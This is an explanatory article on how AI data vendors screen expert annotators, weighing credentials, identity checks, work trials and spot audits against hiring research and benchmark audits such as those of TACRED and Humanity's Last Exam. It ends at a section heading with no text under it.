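Two outside companies, Certn and Zinc, run the checks and ask for seven years of addresses. A cleared check stays valid for five years, so a doctor could lose her licence in that time without the check showing it.

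### The paid trial

Some applicants then do a work trial, a project-like task that typically takes four to six hours. Mercor pays each person for only one trial, whether or not it leads to a contract, but it can withhold payment for incomplete or careless work. The project lead reviews the result and decides whether to make an offer. Applicants who fail get no individual feedback.

A buyer should learn more about performance from four hours of realistic work than from 20 minutes of conversation. The trial also gives conscientious applicants time to think. But applicants still do it unobserved and can spread it over several sessions, so it shares the weakness of the home assessment. They may also work more carefully to win a contract than they will in its third month.

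The project lead may not be an expert in the field either. In an advertisement for junior project staff, who could later become project leads, Mercor says they will "source, vet, and manage the performance of hundreds of domain experts" in fields such as software, medicine and law. No one can know all these subjects well. A project lead can see whether a cardiologist followed the instructions and explained her reasons, but needs another cardiologist to judge whether they are right.

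Applicants rarely find out how close they came to passing. Mercor's support staff don't disclose scores, and the company's guidance doesn't state pass marks. The 30,000 experts Mercor mentioned in March 2026 equal about 6% of the 468,000 people who had applied by February 2025. This isn't an acceptance rate, because the figures come from different dates and many people presumably passed but never worked.

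### Human interviewers return

In 2026, Mercor began advertising for people to interview its experts. One listing, Mercor's *EPM Recruiter*, offers $50 to $60 an hour to vet candidates in law, finance, healthcare and engineering for a "leading AI lab". The recruitment site hackajob reposted it on August 5 as *EPM Recruiter* (2026). A second listing, Mercor's *Expert Interviewer*, offers the same pay to interview engineers who specialise in security research, compilers or code for graphics chips.

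The interviewers see only shortlisted candidates. They talk to each for about 20 minutes and use a rubric to judge the candidate's depth of knowledge, communication and suitability for evaluating AI. They also confirm that the candidate is available and allowed to work, look for warning signs, and recommend that Mercor advance the candidate, hold them, or "pass", which apparently means reject them.

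It's unclear from the listings why Mercor wanted people for this when it already had an AI interviewer. The customer may have asked for them, or Mercor may have found that the program missed things. At $60 an hour, a 20-minute conversation costs $20 in interviewer pay, which is little to spend on someone who may write rubrics for months.

But both listings ask for experience in recruiting or vetting, and neither requires the interviewer to know the field. A recruiter may notice that a supposed surgeon is reading from a screen or can't say where he trained, but she is less likely to notice that his confident answer about a drug interaction is ten years out of date. A rubric would help her catch the error only if its author had anticipated that answer.

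### The relatives and the suspected North Koreans

In April 2026, Forbes published an account of two failures at Mercor, based mostly on unnamed former employees. The first involved the manager of Mercor's work for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Several former employees said that his brother and father were among the "experts" he hired, and that their bonuses came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Foody told staff at a meeting that an employee had embezzled company money and no longer worked there, according to four people familiar with the meeting. He didn't identify the employee or give the amount.

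Two sources said somebody reported the manager in late December 2025, after it emerged that contractors on several projects had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic. They added that Anthropic hadn't known. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company had recovered the bonus payments and the incident hadn't cost customers any money. The former manager and Anthropic declined to comment.

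It is unclear from the account whether the relatives did any work or knew anything about the subject. An identity check probably wouldn't have stopped them, since a manager's father can show his own passport. A work trial wouldn't have helped much either if the manager reviewed his father's work. According to the sources, the scheme was discovered through the bookkeeping.

Until October 2025, Mercor also gave project leads 5% in cash and a further 10% in shares on projects with margins above 30%, according to Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, a Croatian version of the article. A lead could therefore gain by finding cheaper experts, even if they were no better. Mercor then replaced these payments with bonuses based on performance ratings.

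The other failure concerned workers' identities. Five former employees told Forbes of suspicions, dating from November 2024, that North Korean operatives were working for Mercor under stolen identities, in some cases on projects for American developers such as Anthropic. Colleagues reportedly called the suspected operatives "NK" and considered them among the best at programming tasks. One source said they worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered exceptionally good code.

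One of the first people to come under suspicion was a trusted project leader. Forbes reports that fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion and that Mercor fired the person. In another case, a former employee watching a video interview expected to see a home office but saw what looked like a workplace, with several people in the background all wearing the same headphones. Another candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle, a match that transcripts of the interviews would not have revealed.

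Mercor tried several identity-checking systems after these discoveries and set up a team to fight fraud. It now works with Persona and says its detection systems are among the best in the industry. The published account doesn't establish how many of the suspected workers were North Korean or how many got through.

Other companies have had the same problem. Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that a federal judge sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for leading a scheme that placed North Korean workers at more than 100 American companies. His network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans and forged supporting documents.

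If the former employees are right, the suspected workers would have passed an honest coding test but failed an honest identity check. The manager's relatives may have been able to pass the identity check but not the coding test. In the medical project, a licensed physician who pastes everything into a chatbot has a real identity and credential but provides no judgment of her own. Spammers also got into Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" project, despite its name.

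The identity check matters even when the annotator writes good code. Former employees feared that the operatives could see what sort of data AI developers value most, which is a trade secret. A buyer also has legal reasons to care who it pays, and someone who uses a stolen name is hard to hold responsible for a deliberate flaw in their work.

### Scarce talent or measured output?

Vendors disagree about how much a person's background should count. Foody talks about finding "some of the best poets in the world". He brought in the economist Larry Summers, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the cardiologist Eric Topol for APEX, Mercor's test of how well models do professional work. The company surveyed consultants who had worked at firms such as McKinsey about how they spent their time, then had experts write tasks and rubrics to match. This approach implies that the people worth hiring are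 rare and that looking at their careers is the quickest way to find them.

A qualification test is more reliable when candidates are first screened by credential. Suppose one person in 1,000 can judge drug interactions well, and a test passes 95% of those who can and 2% of those who can't. If 100,000 members of the public take it, 95 capable people pass along with 1,998 others, so fewer than 5% of those who pass can do the job. If 1,000 physicians take the same test and 800 of them are capable, 760 capable people pass along with four others. Restricting the test to physicians raises the share of capable candidates from 0.1% to 80%, provided that somebody has checked their credentials.

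A credential also helps when the buyer can't score the work. If nobody at the company knows whether the feverish toddler's parent needs reassurance or a list of danger signs, the company can't score a rater's answer, but it can at least ask people who have treated such children.

One argument for judging annotators by their output is that the buyer is paying for their judgments, not their CVs. A medical licence can't help a buyer choose among licensed physicians, and it doesn't change when one of them gets tired or starts using a chatbot. A buyer that measures the work can also hire a self-taught programmer whom a degree filter would reject, and can stop using a famous professor who turns out to be careless.

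Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, comes closest to this position. In Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), he said that people wrongly think they can get good data by throwing "bodies at a problem". He said Surge collects thousands of signals about its workers, including their keystrokes, answer speed and reviewers' opinions of their work. It also trains models on what the workers produce and checks whether the models improve.

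Chen compares this to ranking web pages, where a search engine has to remove spam and also find the best page among many acceptable ones. Gold items are fairly good at screening out bad work but poor at identifying the best. A checklist can confirm that a poem has eight lines and mentions the moon, but Chen wants a poem that surprises the reader. Chen says that Surge's signals show whether someone is better at poetry, essays or technical documentation.

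Testing one worker by training a model on their output is probably hard, although it seems the most direct test because it measures the result the buyer wants. A few hundred answers will rarely change a large model's performance enough to separate that person's contribution from chance, so the method should work better for groups of workers or for people who produce a lot.

Surge also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Chen doesn't trust public benchmarks, because many contain wrong answers and they favour problems with clear solutions. He prefers to have people hold long conversations with a model and check its work, and he describes these evaluators as experts at the top of their fields. Surge's measurements therefore depend partly on the judgment of people it has already chosen to trust, partly for their backgrounds.

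Mercor also looks beyond careers. When asked what data would make models better at poetry, Foody said he would prefer people whose work finds readers, not just poets who had spent a long time in school. He looks for some agreement among his poets, but not too much, because he also wants unusual cases. Mercor uses language models to spot experts who have become tired or stopped trying.

A company that relied only on output would have promoted the suspected North Korean programmers, while one that checked identities properly would have rejected them before seeing their code. For the toddler's fever, Surge could train a model on a paediatrician's choices and find that it gives shorter answers with more warnings, but someone would still have to decide whether those answers are better for parents.

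## Whether credentials predict good judgments

Personnel psychologists have collected a great deal of data on how well people's careers and test results predict their performance at work. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarises 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares those figures with the mostly lower ones that the same researchers published in 2022.

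### What hiring research found

Both teams rate a method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores on it and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions for everyone, scored by fixed rules) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
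| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none | 53% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

(The last column uses the newer estimate where there is one, and assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves.)

Someone who scores higher than 84% of applicants on a job-knowledge test is one standard deviation above average. With a validity of 0.40, such people perform the job 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 66% of the other applicants. With a validity of 0.10, they would do better than only 54%.

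Even a weak selection method can be useful over many hires. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the average gain per hire by multiplying the method's validity, the spread of performance among workers, and how far above average the people hired had scored. In managerial and professional jobs, they put the standard deviation of output at 48% of the average. The top 30% of applicants score about 1.16 standard deviations above average. Hiring that group by years of education would raise output by about 6%, compared with 22% for a job-knowledge test.

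The newer estimates are lower mainly because they make less use of a statistical correction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its staff will all have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict less than it would among applicants. Researchers therefore used to adjust validities upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had mostly chosen them in other ways, so Sackett and colleagues argue that there was usually little to correct. Some other personnel psychologists think the team dropped corrections that were needed.

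Despite the dispute, methods that assess the work itself generally predict performance better than years of experience do. Sackett and colleagues describe this as an advantage of "samples" of the job over "signs" that someone might be good at it. A degree is a sign, and the written assessment and paid trial are the steps in Mercor's intake process that come closest to samples.

How an employer reads a CV also matters. In the 1998 review, giving applicants points for their training and experience has a validity of 0.11. Having them describe past achievements that show they can do what the job's best performers do, and scoring the descriptions against examples, has a validity of 0.45. A vendor could presumably learn more by asking a cardiologist to describe a time she caught a colleague's dosing error than by counting her years in practice.

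### Why the figure for education is so low

Schmidt and Hunter point out that their education data come from people who had applied for the same job. Applicants for a hospital doctor's job all have medical degrees, so the comparison is only between doctors with more and less education. The 0.10 therefore doesn't show that a medical degree hardly matters.

A vendor that checks its own records could make this mistake. If every rater on a medical project is a licensed physician, licences can't explain any differences between them. The vendor might conclude that licences are useless, start admitting people without them, and only then learn how the requirement had affected the quality of judgments.

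Education also predicted how much people learned in job training, with a validity of 0.20, better than it predicted their job performance. That could be useful to a buyer with long guidelines to teach.

### Why annotation may be different

The performance figures in the 1998 review come mostly from supervisors' ratings. A supervisor sees whether someone turns up on time, helps colleagues and deals calmly with complaints, but the manager of an annotation project may see only the annotators' ratings, often in a subject the manager doesn't know. A method that predicts supervisors' ratings therefore may not predict who will notice that a chatbot has given the wrong dose.

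Schmidt and Hunter also say that their conclusions apply mainly to the middle 62% of American jobs by complexity, such as skilled trades and junior administration. Nearly all of this research predates chatbots, so it doesn't account for applicants who use one on a test they take at home.

Results vary a lot even among ordinary jobs. Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, with validity above 0.18 in nine settings out of ten. The same lower limit for years of experience is -0.07, so in some jobs people with more experience do slightly worse. The ranking of the methods seems more likely to apply to annotation than the exact figures.

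### When experience turns into skill

Experience does make some people very good at their jobs. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters and nurses, had very different opinions of experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition if the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes in their work, and if they get enough practice and good feedback to learn those patterns. Firefighters often work under both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly don't, however experienced they are.

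Kahneman and Klein add that experts can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are skilled at a particular task.

Years of medical practice may prepare a doctor better for the question about warfarin than for the one about the toddler's fever. An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes, so she has probably learned a lot about doses. A paediatrician learns to recognise a seriously ill toddler because some of the children she sees turn out to be seriously ill. But neither has had much chance to learn which of two written answers would lead a worried parent to do the right thing at home, because no one tells the doctor what happened after the parent read the answer.

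In most annotation work, raters don't find out which of their choices were good, so a rater who compares thousands of answers may become faster and more confident but no more accurate.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers who use experts often don't explain what makes them experts. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that mentioned experts or non-experts in their titles. They found no explicit criterion for expertise in 51 of them, and for 29 papers they couldn't infer one from other details, such as a description of the participants. The most common bases they identified were profession (31 papers) and education or certification (30), with some papers counted under both. Work experience came next, with 20.

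The label "expert" can cover people with very different qualifications. In one of the papers, the "experts in biology" who tested a system were three graduate students and an undergraduate, while in another, the experts were board-certified dermatologists.

In a larger and newer review, *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks. Reporting seems better here than Díaz and Smith found, but they were looking for a criterion, while this count includes any usable description of expertise. For 24% of the tasks, the papers mentioned how well annotators knew the language, and for only 18.7%, whether they had received training. Some annotators may have received training that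 the papers didn't mention.

Some teams don't rely on credentials alone. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) selected, trained and examined specialists before letting them write tasks for the test of Russian-language models described in *Eye of Judgement*. Reviewers still sent 16% of the tasks back for revision.

### Where the right field makes a large difference

The best-known evidence in favour of credentials comes from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Skilled outsiders, often experts in another science, answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They could search the web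 freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

The outsiders had enough education, ability and time, but they scored only nine points above guessing because their doctorates were in the wrong field. A vendor that asks for "a PhD" without naming a field may therefore gain very little from the requirement.

The gap between experts and outsiders is probably wider here than on everyday questions, because Rein and colleagues paid writers bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders couldn't. Experts in the relevant field still missed about a third of the questions, so a buyer relying on one expert's answer would often have been wrong.

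GPQA became famous as a test of AI models. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, and within about a year OpenAI's o1 had outscored the human experts. Developers have since moved on to harder question sets such as Humanity's Last Exam and to tests of professional work such as HealthBench and GDPval. GPQA's human scores are still useful because they show what people could do without help from a capable chatbot.

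### Experts, students and crowdworkers on the same task

Few studies give credentialed and uncredentialed people the same annotation task. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) come close in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They had crowdworkers, students and an expert label 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, trained several models on each group's labels, and tested the models on 924 other sentences labelled by two experienced annotators.

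In the easy version, annotators chose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the hard version, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being reviewed. The models received an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of their answers that were right with the share of the right answers they found.

| Training labels from | Easy version, range across four models | Hard version, range across four models |
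|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, majority of three | 77.0 to 86.0 | 51.3 to 65.5 |
| Students, majority of three | 77.8 to 86.4 | 56.8 to 69.3 |
| One expert | 78.3 to 86.4 | 61.7 to 71.5 |

For any given model, the expert's labels were better than the crowdworkers' by 0.1 to 1.3 points on the easy version of the task and by 4.8 to 12.7 points on the hard one, so a buyer with the easy task would have gained little by hiring an expert.

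The hard result doesn't show how much a credential helps, though. The expert was a doctoral student with no qualification in restaurants, who knew the task from helping to produce the original labels for these reviews. The student also had a large head start, because the job was to check existing labels. The student accepted 1,333 of them, changed 92 and removed 10.

The students' results are perhaps more informative. Most of the students and crowdworkers had little or no annotation experience, yet on the hard version, models trained on the students' labels scored 3.7 to 5.5 points higher than those trained on the crowdworkers'. The students were in computer-related subjects, took part for course credit and may simply have been more careful. On the easy version, however, two students misread the guidelines and gave every sentence an opinion about every category, so a sentence praising the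 soup was also labelled "neutral" for price and atmosphere.

Other comparisons suggest that ordinary people can do well when the task is within their ability. In *Why They Link* (2026), crowdworkers labelled people's reasons for putting links in social media posts, and their labels agreed with experts' labels with a kappa of 0.79. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), crowdworkers rated charts from 1 to 5. Their ratings differed from the experts' by 0.54 to 0.59 points on average, and from one another's by 0.64 to 0.70. One would expect the smaller gap with experts if everyone was aiming at roughly the same score and the experts were more consistent, because the gap between two crowdworkers includes both people's errors.

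### How often qualified people agree

People with the same credential can reach different judgments, which suggests that a credential doesn't guarantee a good one. OpenAI built HealthBench (2025) with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. These physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas examined.

For GDPval (2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. Graders compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, about the same as the 73% agreement among OpenAI's own researchers when they compared summaries in 2020.

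Suppose that one of the two pieces of work in each comparison really is better, and that each grader picks it with probability p, making errors independently. Two graders then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. Each professional would therefore be wrong nearly one time in five in their own field. But some of the disagreements may come from different priorities rather than errors.

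#### Three experts on empathy

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) examined why experts disagree. Three communication specialists, all co-authors, read 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to be supportive. They rated the support on 21 questions from four rating schemes.

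For each question, Kumar and colleagues calculated agreement between pairs of experts, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The median was 0.58, with a range of 0.11 to 0.84. The experts mostly agreed about things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter had given practical advice or asked a question, but agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues call such differences "reasonable disagreements" and advise against treating any one expert's ratings as the truth.

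The crowdworkers agreed with the experts less (median kappa 0.33) than the experts agreed with one another. They gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In almost half of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's feelings or shown understanding. For example, when a supporter tells someone in distress that "we all wish things were different", an expert may notice that the reply dismisses the person's problem, while a crowdworker may credit the supporter's good intentions.

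The results so far seem to favor credentials, but one of the four collections also includes evidence against them. In that collection, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, and on six of nine questions the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. The median kappa was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both have given generous scores out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if neither group judges empathy well. They may be right, but the better credential still depends on what the buyer wants to measure. A company that wants users to feel understood has some reason to prefer raters who can predict how users feel, while a company that trains counsellors would want the communication professors.

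#### Linguistics students and a senior researcher

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) tested people with some relevant training. They taught 24 linguistics undergraduates a theory of how language expresses opinions, and the students practised it for a semester. The students then labelled sentences from TED talks by whether the speaker was expressing a feeling, judging a person or assessing a thing. A senior researcher who knew the theory well labelled a sample of 440 sentences, and three language models also labelled sentences.

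The table shows agreement corrected for chance.

| Who was compared | Feelings | Judging people | Assessing things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the senior researcher together | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Each model with the senior researcher | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

All of these figures are low. The comparison with the models is rough, since the second row covers three people at a time and the third row covers pairs. But a semester of training doesn't seem to have made the students reliable at this task. Many of the disagreements were hard to settle. For the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose the label for assessing things and another the label for judging people. The guidelines support the first student's choice, although Imamovic and colleagues admit that the speaker may also be criticising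 the people responsible.

In talks about entertainment, the students agreed fairly well with each other about which sentences expressed an opinion, but they agreed with the senior researcher less than on almost any other subject. The students may have shared a mistake, or the senior researcher's judgments may have been unusual. There was no way to check, because the study had only one person at that level.

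Hiring several experts from the same background would not fully solve this. The two clinicians who made the same mistake about asthma were both qualified, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that similar experts can agree strongly while reinforcing one another's biases.

### How much a credential should count

A credential gives a buyer information about the group a person belongs to. Suppose that physicians correctly answer an average of 85% of the medical project's gold items about drugs, and people with no medical training answer 70%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points within each group. A physician picked at random would be more accurate than a layperson picked at random about 91% of the time, so the licence is very helpful if the buyer knows nothing else. Yet about one physician in six would score below 77%, and the buyer couldn't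 identify them from the licence.

The same licence may predict accuracy much less well on another task. If physicians averaged 72% and laypeople 70% at spotting sentences that a parent would misunderstand, a randomly chosen physician would be a better judge than a randomly chosen layperson only 57% of the time.

Once the buyer has seen some of a person's answers, it can combine them with the group average. A common method adds imaginary gold items to the person's results, answered at the group's average accuracy. The number of imaginary items is m(1 − m)/s² − 1, where m is the group's average accuracy and s is the standard deviation of accuracy within the group. For the drug questions, this adds about 19 items at 85% accuracy for a physician and about 32 at 70% for a layperson.

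Now each of them answers 20 real gold items. The physician gets 14 right, and the layperson gets 18 right. The physician's estimated accuracy is then (0.85 × 19 + 14)/(19 + 20), or about 77%, and the layperson's is (0.70 × 32 + 18)/(32 + 20), or about 78%. These 20 answers are enough to cancel the advantage that the physician's degree gave her. If she went on to answer 100 items and still got 70% right, her estimate would fall to about 72%, and her degree would hardly affect it.

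Screening with gold items works only if annotators answer the items themselves and the items resemble the rest of the job. Questions like the one about the toddler's fever have no gold items, so the buyer can't use this method to tell the best paediatricians from the worst.

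## Spot audits of finished work

In a spot audit, someone the buyer trusts checks a sample of the annotators' finished work, whereas gold items test annotators on questions answered in advance. Spot audits work for written answers and rubrics as well as labels. Annotators can't recognise the items that will be checked, because the sample is chosen after the work is done.

### How an audit runs

Klie and colleagues recommend collecting annotations in batches and checking each batch before moving on. A reviewer inspects a sample, and if the error rate is too high, the buyer can return the batch for correction, pass difficult items to more experienced people, rewrite the guidelines or retrain the annotators. The buyer can also remove an annotator and have someone else redo the work, though Klie and colleagues think the annotator should still be paid unless there is compelling evidence of fraud.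 After several good batches, the reviewer can inspect a smaller share.

The pattern of errors helps the buyer choose among these. If one physician in the medical project made most of the errors, retraining or removing her may solve the problem. If all the physicians confuse the same two categories, the guidelines are probably at fault.

The reviewer has to pick items at random to estimate the error rate of the whole batch. Checking only suspicious items finds more errors per hour, but the error rate among them is a poor guide to the rate in the rest. Even a random sample leaves a margin of uncertainty, which can be surprisingly wide.

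| Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 5 in 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 25 in 500 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.3% |

If an audit finds five errors in 100 items, the lower end of the interval is the true error rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain five or more errors. The upper end is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain five or fewer. In large samples, the margin on either side is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate found and n is the number of items inspected. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many items.

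An audit large enough to estimate a project's overall error rate can still be too small to judge individual annotators. If 50 annotators did equal shares of the work, a sample of 500 items gives the overall error rate to within about two percentage points but contains only about ten items from each person. Someone with no errors in ten items could still be wrong nearly a third of the time.

### What published projects report

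Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 298 had people label or write the text. Of these, 26% filtered annotators by their past record, 18% used qualification tests and 9% used control questions (gold items). Fifty-two percent reported how much their annotators agreed, but only 18% reported an error rate.

Some projects may have done checks that their papers didn't mention. But all the papers came from leading conferences and journals, so their quality control was probably better than usual. Klie labelled all the papers, which took more than 100 hours, and then rechecked them. Because Klie worked alone, the survey has no agreement figure of its own.

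Across the papers, the median reported error rate was 6%. Most of the estimates came from samples, with a median size of 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many seem to have picked a round number. Finding 12 errors in 200 items gives an estimate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues advise inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

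### The 300 sentences from TACRED

TACRED is a dataset of 106,264 sentences in which crowdworkers labelled how two people or things are related, such as a person and their city of birth. Its makers checked a random sample of 300 sentences and judged 93.3% of the labels correct.

Other researchers doubted this because models kept making what looked like mistakes on the dataset. Paying trained annotators to check the whole dataset would have cost too much, so for *TACRED Revisited* (2020), Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig checked the 5,000 sentences that 49 models had most often got wrong. More than half had the wrong label. Because the sentences weren't chosen at random, this didn't show how many labels were wrong overall.

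Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) then had crowdworkers relabel the whole dataset for *Re-TACRED*. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences. Three models scored between 66 and 70 out of 100 on the old labels, and between 79 and 85 when the researchers trained and tested them on the new ones.

Sampling error can't explain the difference between 6.7% and 23.9%, because 20 errors in 300 gives a confidence interval of about 4% to 10%. The two checks also used different standards. Stoica and colleagues changed some definitions. For example, they counted an organisation as located in a city if it had a branch there, while the old rule required its headquarters to be there. Some of the labels counted as errors in the 23.9% were therefore correct under the old rules.

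The new annotators could also give answers that the original ones couldn't. In about 5% of sentences, the dataset gave one of the two entities the wrong type, for example by listing the Thomas More Law Center as a person. The original annotators saw only relations that fitted that type, so the right answer wasn't on their list. Stoica and colleagues let the new annotators report the mistake and choose from a wider list.

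They also screened the new annotators more strictly. Applicants needed a perfect score on a qualification test, and one in five sentences was a gold item. Some people worked hard to pass the test and then answered at random. The researchers required at least 80% accuracy on the gold items, which removed about a tenth of the annotators.

### Seeing the first answer

A reviewer can label the sampled items without seeing the annotator's answers (blind re-annotation) or look at each answer and mark it right or wrong. Marking is faster, and it is often more practical for written answers because two people rarely write the same paragraph. But it makes the reviewer more likely to agree with the annotator, since a plausible answer is easy to approve without working out the right one.

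Suppose annotators got 100 of 500 audited answers wrong. A reviewer working blind notices 90 of the errors but also makes 20 mistakes of her own, so she disagrees with 110 answers, and someone has to settle each disagreement. A reviewer who sees the answers notices only 50 of the errors and wrongly rejects four good answers, so he reports an error rate of about 11% when the true rate is 20%.

This may have happened with TACRED. Three-quarters of the labels that changed were originally "no relation". A reviewer who sees that label next to a sentence may find it reasonable, while someone who starts with a list of possible relations has to look for one. The published accounts don't show how much this contributed.

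Klie and colleagues describe a compromise for tasks that involve writing. One person writes a question and its answer, and a second person picks the best answer to the question from several. If their answers differ, someone examines the item. In the medical project, the buyer could ask a reviewer whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together before showing her the annotator's answer.

### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

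Audits of expert-written questions have found more errors than the TACRED audits did. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and every contributor with an accepted question could become a co-author.

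The organisers first tested each question on several leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then graded these questions and suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved the best ones.

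The first step tends to let wrong answers through. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 80% of the others. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions that the models get wrong. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. About 21% of the remaining questions are now faulty, compared with 5% at the start. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, about half of those remaining would be faulty. This can also happen when a vendor pays experts to write questions that a chatbot gets wrong.

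The reviewers therefore had to catch a lot of errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers also invited the public to report errors until March 21, 2025, and replaced the questions that people flagged, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

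### What the auditors found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It checked the answers with outside experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

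Contributors were allowed to use unpublished findings, so an answer could contradict published research and still be right. But that seems unlikely to explain nearly a third of the answers.

The organisers responded in September 2025 with a revised paper and their own check, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar subset, or 25% under a counting method closer to FutureHouse's. Even 18% is high for a test on which most leading models were then scoring below 30%.

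For *HLE-Verified*, an Alibaba project, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried to solve it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two independent teams proposed repairs, and left 689 as uncertain, with a note on the kind of expert who might settle each one.

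Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which normally doesn't affect a model's score. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the full revised test.

Some of the corrections are debatable too. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Annotators had to work out how often a model doing both jobs would accept its own draft. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. The auditors changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer might prefer the original.

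Two later audits of the physics questions got very different results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely read questions had a wrong or physically impossible answer in the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited the 98 of 202 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its answer key, four to the grading program, and only eight to mistakes by the model.

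The second audit counted more kinds of fault, including ambiguous wording and missing assumptions. It also focused on questions likely to be faulty. Even if no unaudited question was faulty, the 86 faulty ones would make up 43% of all 202. Removing the faulty questions and improving the grading raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

That corrected score may be somewhat too high. The auditors looked only at questions the model had apparently failed, so they couldn't find cases where the model and the key had the same wrong answer.

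### Errors that models help to find

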